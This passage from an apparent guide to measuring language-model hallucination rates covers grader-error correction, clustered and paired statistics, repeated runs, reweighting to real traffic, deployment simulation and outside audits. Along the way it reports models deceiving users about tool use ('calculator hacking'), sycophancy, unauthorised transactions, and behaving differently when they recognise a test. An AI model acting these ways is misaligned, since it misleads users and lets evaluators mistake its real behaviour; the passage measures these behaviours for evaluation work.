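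In the running example, suppose the tester has 1,000 graded answers and human labels for 100 false and 200 sound answers. The corrected rate is 3.9%, with an interval from 0.4% to 7.4%. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity and only 1% from uncertainty about its sensitivity. Labelling 2,000 sound answers instead of 200 narrows the interval to between 1.7% and 6.1%. When hallucinations are rare, most of the human effort should therefore go into measuring how often the grader flags sound answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

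*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust for these errors and included the uncertainty of both accuracy rates in their intervals. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so a sample of that size would be far too small for measuring a hallucination rate of 2% or 3%.

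### Claims from the same answer

The basic formula assumes that the results are independent. Claims from the same answer are not independent, because false claims tend to cluster. A tester therefore gets less information from 1,000 claims spread across 50 answers than from 1,000 separate questions.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The tester adds up the deviations from the average within each answer before squaring them:

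$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{answers}} \Big(\text{false claims} - \text{rate} \times \text{claims in the answer}\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 claims are false, and 10 of the 50 answers contain six false claims each. At a rate of 6%, the expected number per answer is 1.2. Each of the 10 answers with false claims adds $4.8^2$ to the sum of squared differences, and each of the other 40 adds $1.2^2$, for a total of 288. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.3%, compared with 4.5% to 7.5% if the claims were treated as independent. If three answers contained all 60 false claims, the margin would be 6.6 points each way.

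Miller measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.1 for a set of school reading questions. A tester can't guess the ratio in advance, but can compute the clustered error from the same answers used to compute the rate.

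For a fixed grading budget, checking a few claims from each of many answers, as HalluHard does, is usually better than checking every claim from a few answers. A test with several turns needs larger clusters because the answers in one conversation also share errors.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose model A hallucinates on 60 of 1,000 questions and model B on 45. If the tester treats the results as separate samples, the difference is 1.5 points with a margin of error of 1.95 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

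But both models may stumble over many of the same questions. Say 40 questions defeated both, 20 only A and 5 only B. The 40 shared failures tell the tester nothing about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(20 + 5)/1000 - 0.015^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0050,$$

which gives an interval from 0.5 to 2.5 points in B's favour. The same answers now support a conclusion, at no extra cost. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and urges testers to publish the paired difference, because readers can't work it out from two separate rates. If the questions come in groups, the tester should cluster the differences as well.

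Pairing doesn't remove a grader's bias. If the grader flags more of A's sound answers than B's, the paired difference includes that as well.

### Asking the same question more than once

Repeating each question averages out some of the luck in how the software picks tokens. If a tester asks each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of the rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance within a question}}{K}\right).$$

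Running each question more times reduces only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs, the money is better spent on new questions.

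A tester who asks each of 1,000 questions five times has 5,000 answers but still only 1,000 questions. Using 5,000 as the sample size in the basic formula would make the interval too narrow. The tester should average the five results for each question, then compute the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

The balance between the two parts varies from test to test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong. On questions about whether an argument is valid, they changed their answers between runs more often. Repeating questions therefore helps more with the argument questions than with the table problems, which need more questions instead.

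Setting the temperature to 0 takes less computation than repeating each question, but Miller advises against using it to reduce variation unless users will run the model at that setting. In his example with true-or-false questions, the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeats no longer help. The change can also shift the average score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that answers may still differ at a temperature of 0, because the way a provider groups requests on its servers can affect the output.

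### Requiring every answer to be right

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same questions each time, which an average rate does not. A model with a 10% hallucination rate may fail on the same 100 questions out of 1,000 in every run, or it may have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question in each run. Over five runs, the first model would give a false answer at least once to 10% of the questions, and the second to 41%.

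Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure this kind of consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The researchers used these six answers to calculate the chance that four drawn at random would all be right. If five of the six are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so the question scores one third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The table gives the averages for the five best models.

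| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. If each answer independently had about a 97% chance of being right, only 60% of families would pass. The actual figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Distinguishing the two kinds of question takes more than one run.

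The test counts wrong answers of every kind, so these figures are not hallucination rates. Of the wrong answers, 73% were errors in reading an image, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. In about 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which is closer to what most testers mean by hallucination. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for all 16 answers from 67.4% to 63.0%. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the failure rates would be lower on easy questions picked at random.

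With a different scoring rule, the same method would work for hallucinations. The tester would ask each question several times and report both the share of questions the model never answered falsely, counting abstentions as safe, and the share it answered correctly every time.

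## Estimating the rate in systems people use

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrongly without web search. It also reported that 4.5% of the model's factual claims were wrong on prompts like those people type into ChatGPT, with search on. The two hallucination rates differ partly because of search and because one is a share of questions and the other a share of claims. They also differ because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the birth dates of little-known artists, that people rarely ask a chatbot for.

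A benchmark rate applies to the benchmark's questions and settings. To turn it into a rate for a product, a tester has to find out what people ask the product and how it answers.

### Reweighting a test

If an operator knows roughly what people ask, an existing test may be enough. The tester sorts requests into types, measures the hallucination rate for each type, and weights each rate by that type's share of real requests. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's requests are easy questions with a rate of 2%, 20% are harder ones with a rate of 6%, and 10% are about obscure details, with a rate of 40%. The overall rate is

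$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.20 \times 6\% + 0.10 \times 40\% = 6.6\%.$$

A test made up only of the hardest type would give a rate of 40%, six times as high. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one estimates how often users get a false answer.

The hardest type contributes 4.0 of the 6.6 points, so a tenth of the requests produces about 60% of the false answers. The estimate depends heavily on that type's share. If that share is 15% instead of 10%, and easy questions make up 65%, the overall rate rises to 8.5%. Operators can estimate the shares by running a classifier over a sample of requests. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.2, using a language model to pick out prompts on subjects such as tax, law and current events.

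Testing more hard questions than their share of traffic can also reduce the margin of error. In this example, the margin is 1.4 points each way if 1,000 graded answers are divided in proportion to traffic, and 1.2 points if they are divided into 500 easy questions, 250 harder ones and 250 of the hardest.

Reweighting can't correct for differences within a type. If a benchmark's legal questions are harder than the ones people ask, the estimated rate will be too high even when those questions have the right weight. Reweighting also can't supply a rate for a type the test leaves out. If 5% of requests come with a photograph and the test has no photographs, the overall rate in the example could be anything from 6.3% to 11.3%.

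Many tasks, such as rewording an email, require no factual claims. If such tasks make up half of all requests, leaving them out doubles the share of responses with an error but doesn't change the share of claims that are false. A report should therefore state whether its sample includes them.

### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

Starting from real prompts avoids much of this work. For its GPT-5 report, OpenAI chose prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, had models answer them with browsing on, and looked for errors using the grading model that agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI's chart of the results also gives the average number of correct claims per response. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

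| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 340 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1,120 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 630 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1,010 |

GPT-5-thinking's error rates per claim and per response are nearly equal, which looks odd because each response has about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The published 4.8% is much lower because it excludes responses with only minor errors, and because several errors often occur in the same response. The chart doesn't show how much each of these contributes. Counting minor errors too, between 4.8% and 34% of responses contain an error of any kind. The upper limit would apply if all 340 wrong claims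 were in different responses.

GPT-5-thinking made about 6% fewer correct claims per response than o3, but 70% fewer wrong ones. This helps to rule out another explanation, that the newer model just said less.

OpenAI made the same kind of measurement for GPT-5.2 four months later. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking version performed as well as its predecessors or slightly better, and with browsing on, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five subject areas. The news site Aigazine gives overall figures for three models:

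| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both reports. Between August and December, its error rate per claim fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its rate per response rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits responses into claims, since an update to the model would be unlikely to cause such large changes in opposite directions.

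Every response with a major error contains at least one wrong claim, so the December responses must have averaged at least six or seven claims. If they averaged about 7.5, as in August, almost every wrong claim would have to be a major error in a separate response. More likely, the responses were longer or the grader listed more claims. The December figures can be used to compare the three models with each other, but not to show progress since August.

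A test on real prompts can still use unrealistic settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, on a set of ChatGPT queries, responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1. For that comparison, OpenAI turned search on and set reasoning effort to the maximum, which many users never choose.

### What the 2026 reports measure

The hallucinations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test records whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra, released in September 2026, did both less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning effort.

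OpenAI warns that these rates should be far higher than the true rates in production, as with any test built from known failures. The comparison may also favour Astra if Sol made some of the flagged errors, because nobody has yet collected Astra's errors. Users flag only errors they notice, so the set leaves out false statements that everyone believed.

Results on flagged conversations can still show whether a company has fixed known problems, but companies sometimes publish them only as a relative change. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which records companies' claims, lists two such changes for GPT-5.5 Instant: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether a 52.5% fall was from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

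Astra's launch announcement did include a hallucination rate, but the figure changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the announcement first put the rate at 4.2%, then at 2% later that afternoon, and at 4.2% again by the next evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that, depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run, most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", which is nearly as large as a 4% rate itself.

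Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. With 5,000, the margin would be 0.6 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop to 2%.

The announcement also says that each score is the highest the model achieved at any effort level. Picking the best setting after the test makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a true hallucination rate of 4% at each of four settings, and a tester tries each setting on 500 new questions. The lowest of the four measured rates will average about 3.1%. Most users will also run the model at a different setting from the one reported.

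Neither Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview nor Google's FACTS suite, both described earlier, gives a hallucination rate for what people ask Claude or Gemini.

### Replaying stored conversations

A company can use its own traffic in two ways. It can replay old conversations with a new model, or it can check the answers that users are actually getting. OpenAI developed the first approach into a procedure it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

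1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close to the product as possible.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grader's instructions, and calculate how often it finds each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same grader on real responses from the new model and compare the rates.

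The last step can show that a prediction was wrong, which most tests cannot do. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. Hallucination as such was not one of them, but the procedure would also work for false claims.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the same held for hallucinations, a predicted rate of 4% would typically mean a real rate of about 2.7% or 6%. Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. (In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.)

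For GPT-5.4, simulation was also no more accurate on average than the simplest forecast, that the rates would not change, and it came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. But it beat that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Those cases matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is worse in some respect.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. The prompts and the model now matched the original conversations, but large errors remained, so they must have come from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to simulate because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay.

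This would matter a lot for hallucinations, since search can halve the rate. Suppose a user asked in March who held an office, and the company replays the question in June. The model may find a newer page and name the new office-holder. A grader with the March answer would count that as an error, even though it would be correct in June.

Replayed conversations also contain the old model's earlier answers. If those include a false statement, the new model may build on it (see the section on how errors develop), so the new model's measured rate will include some errors that began with the old one. Because only one response in each replay is new, the method also can't measure how the new model's own errors would add up over a conversation. In early experiments, OpenAI found no clear improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments concerned other kinds of misbehaviour.

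### Sampling live answers

Checking a sample of live answers avoids having to imitate the product, because those answers were produced with its real router, search results, stored memories and filters. Companies often do this during an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new model or the old one, so that both groups ask much the same mix of questions.

The GPT-5.2 report estimates a rate of deception. OpenAI ran monitors over the model's reasoning in a large sample of A/B-test traffic and classed 1.6% of it as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This isn't a hallucination rate, because the categories include invented facts and citations but not honest mistakes.

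The ranking was reversed on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. With strict instructions about the form of the answer, GPT-5.2 failed 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 34.3%. OpenAI traced part of the problem to instructions like "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the image is missing. Such requests may be rare in ChatGPT, but a company whose software always requires only a number in reply could see failure rates much closer to 88.8% than to 1.6%.

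Offline and live results can also agree. When OpenAI tested GPT-5-main for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), its score on a fixed set of prompts was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so a product can change by different amounts for different groups.

To measure hallucinations this way, an operator would take a random sample of responses, remove personal details, have a grader check the claims, and have people check some of the grader's verdicts. A regular sample needs to be fairly large to detect a change. With 1,000 responses a month, a rise from 5% to 7% has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so it could be chance. The other drawback is that users have already read any false answers the operator finds.

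### Whose conversations are in the sample

Both methods require someone to process private conversations, and the rules that protect users affect the estimate. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and it automatically removed identifying information. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface and the coding tool Codex. They excluded every conversation with an attached file for technical reasons.

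A hallucination rate estimated from this sample would leave out businesses that use ChatGPT Enterprise and most questions about uploaded documents. People who choose a temporary chat for a medical or legal worry may also ask different questions from everyone else. A larger sample of the remaining conversations wouldn't fill these gaps. An operator can at least report what share of all traffic the sample covers and test the missing parts separately with volunteers or invented documents.

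Outsiders have no access to such logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can substitute for them. OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those in its own traffic. The WildChat predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. They are accurate enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 10%, but not 4% from 6%.

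Traffic also changes, partly because models improve. If a new model halved the rate for every type of question in the chatbot with an overall rate of 6.6%, to 1%, 3% and 20%, replaying old conversations would give an overall rate of 3.3%. But if users noticed the improvement and started asking more difficult questions, so that the shares became 60%, 15% and 25%, the live rate would be 6.1%, almost as high as before.

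The operator should publish the rate for each type along with the total. Williams and colleagues found that using the newest available conversations also helps.

### Test conditions that differ from the product

Outside testers often reach models through the developer interface, because a program can send thousands of questions that way, but the answers may differ from those in the app. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, audited the election information that chatbots give in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The audit tested six models in June 2026 with web search on, five of them through the developer interface. The questions for Meta's chatbot were typed by hand, because Meta offered no comparable interface.

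They warn that the developer interface doesn't necessarily include the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October, ChatGPT was showing registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. A test through the developer interface in June would probably have missed this feature.

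Companies' own tests can have the same limitation. OpenAI ran the deception tests for Astra without the standard instructions that all its products include to prevent such behaviour. In another test, on unwanted actions in workplace software, it measured the effect of a product's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without the usual policy on asking for confirmation, and in 7.4% with it. For Astra, the same policy lowered the rate only from 6.8% to 4.3%. Testers therefore cannot apply one standard correction for missing instructions to every model.

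A more reliable method is for the tester to enter 100 or 200 of the questions into the app by hand and compare the answers with those from the developer interface. If they differ clearly, the rest of the test results apply only to the developer interface.

### Outside audits

The election audit covered ten US states. For each state, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions about topics such as postal voting and identification, and compiled complete answers from official sources in advance. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish. A language model looked for possible faults in the answers, and seven analysts made the final decisions.

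In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The report's figure of 29% for faulty answers includes both groups. An omission can keep someone from voting, but it isn't a false statement, so 12% is closer to a hallucination rate than 29% is. In Spanish, 18% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate.

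GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%, and the other four models answered between 61% and 66%. With 150 questions per model, chance could explain the gap between the first two, but not their lead over the other four.

These rates don't apply to the whole country. The researchers chose the ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. Adjusting for that choice would require testing the other states. A reader can adjust for language by reweighting. If one question in ten is in Spanish, the combined rate for these ten states is 12.6%.

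Another audit from the same spring found a much higher rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Both audits covered election questions, but their rates do not necessarily conflict. Forum AI counted answers with any error, and a question about election news may call for more claims than one about a registration deadline.

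Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots the same questions every day. Its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, lists consistency as one of five criteria, along with factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the team asked leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

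Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Whether a person gets the right answer can depend on the day they ask.

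Even with ten weeks of daily repeats, 22 questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely for what British users ask. The design is much better at showing how stable the answers are. Answers may change from one day to the next because the software picked different tokens by chance, because the company changed the model or its search results, or for some other reason. Asking each question several times a day would help to distinguish chance from a change to the system. Chance is the likely cause if the answers differ within a day, but the system has probably changed if all of them change overnight and stay changed.

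### Counting known cases

Public databases collect court filings that cited cases an AI model had invented. They are useful evidence of harm, because each entry is a real document that reached a court. But they don't give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, and the databases contain only the invented citations that someone caught.

Even the trend is hard to interpret. Suppose a database lists 200 cases of invented citations one year and 400 the next. If lawyers used AI for four times as many filings in the second year, the rate of listed cases per AI-assisted filing halved. If judges also started checking citations with software and caught twice as large a share of the invented ones, the true rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level.

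To get a rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings and look up every citation. If 6 of 2,000 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be 0.3%. This rate would measure how often the errors get past the people who are supposed to check for them. Researchers could learn little from it about how often the model invents cases, since careful lawyers remove false citations before they file.

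### When a model recognises a test

A test can match the product in every setting and still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, the figure was almost 100%.

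This shows that GPT-5.2 can tell the difference when asked, not that it hallucinates less during a test. But models also sometimes reason in writing, unprompted, about how a grader will score them. Suppose a model gives false answers 6% of the time in ordinary use but 3% of the time when it recognises a test, because it then checks its answers more carefully. If it recognises every test question, the measured rate will be half the true one.

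The measured hallucination rate could also be too high. A model that has learned that tests reward accuracy may guess on a test question when it would tell a real user that it doesn't know.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, but outside testers rarely have access to them. They can instead write each question in two versions, one in the usual exam format and one as a user might ask it mid-conversation. If the false-answer rates differ by more than the margin of error, the rate from the conversational version is the better guide to everyday use.
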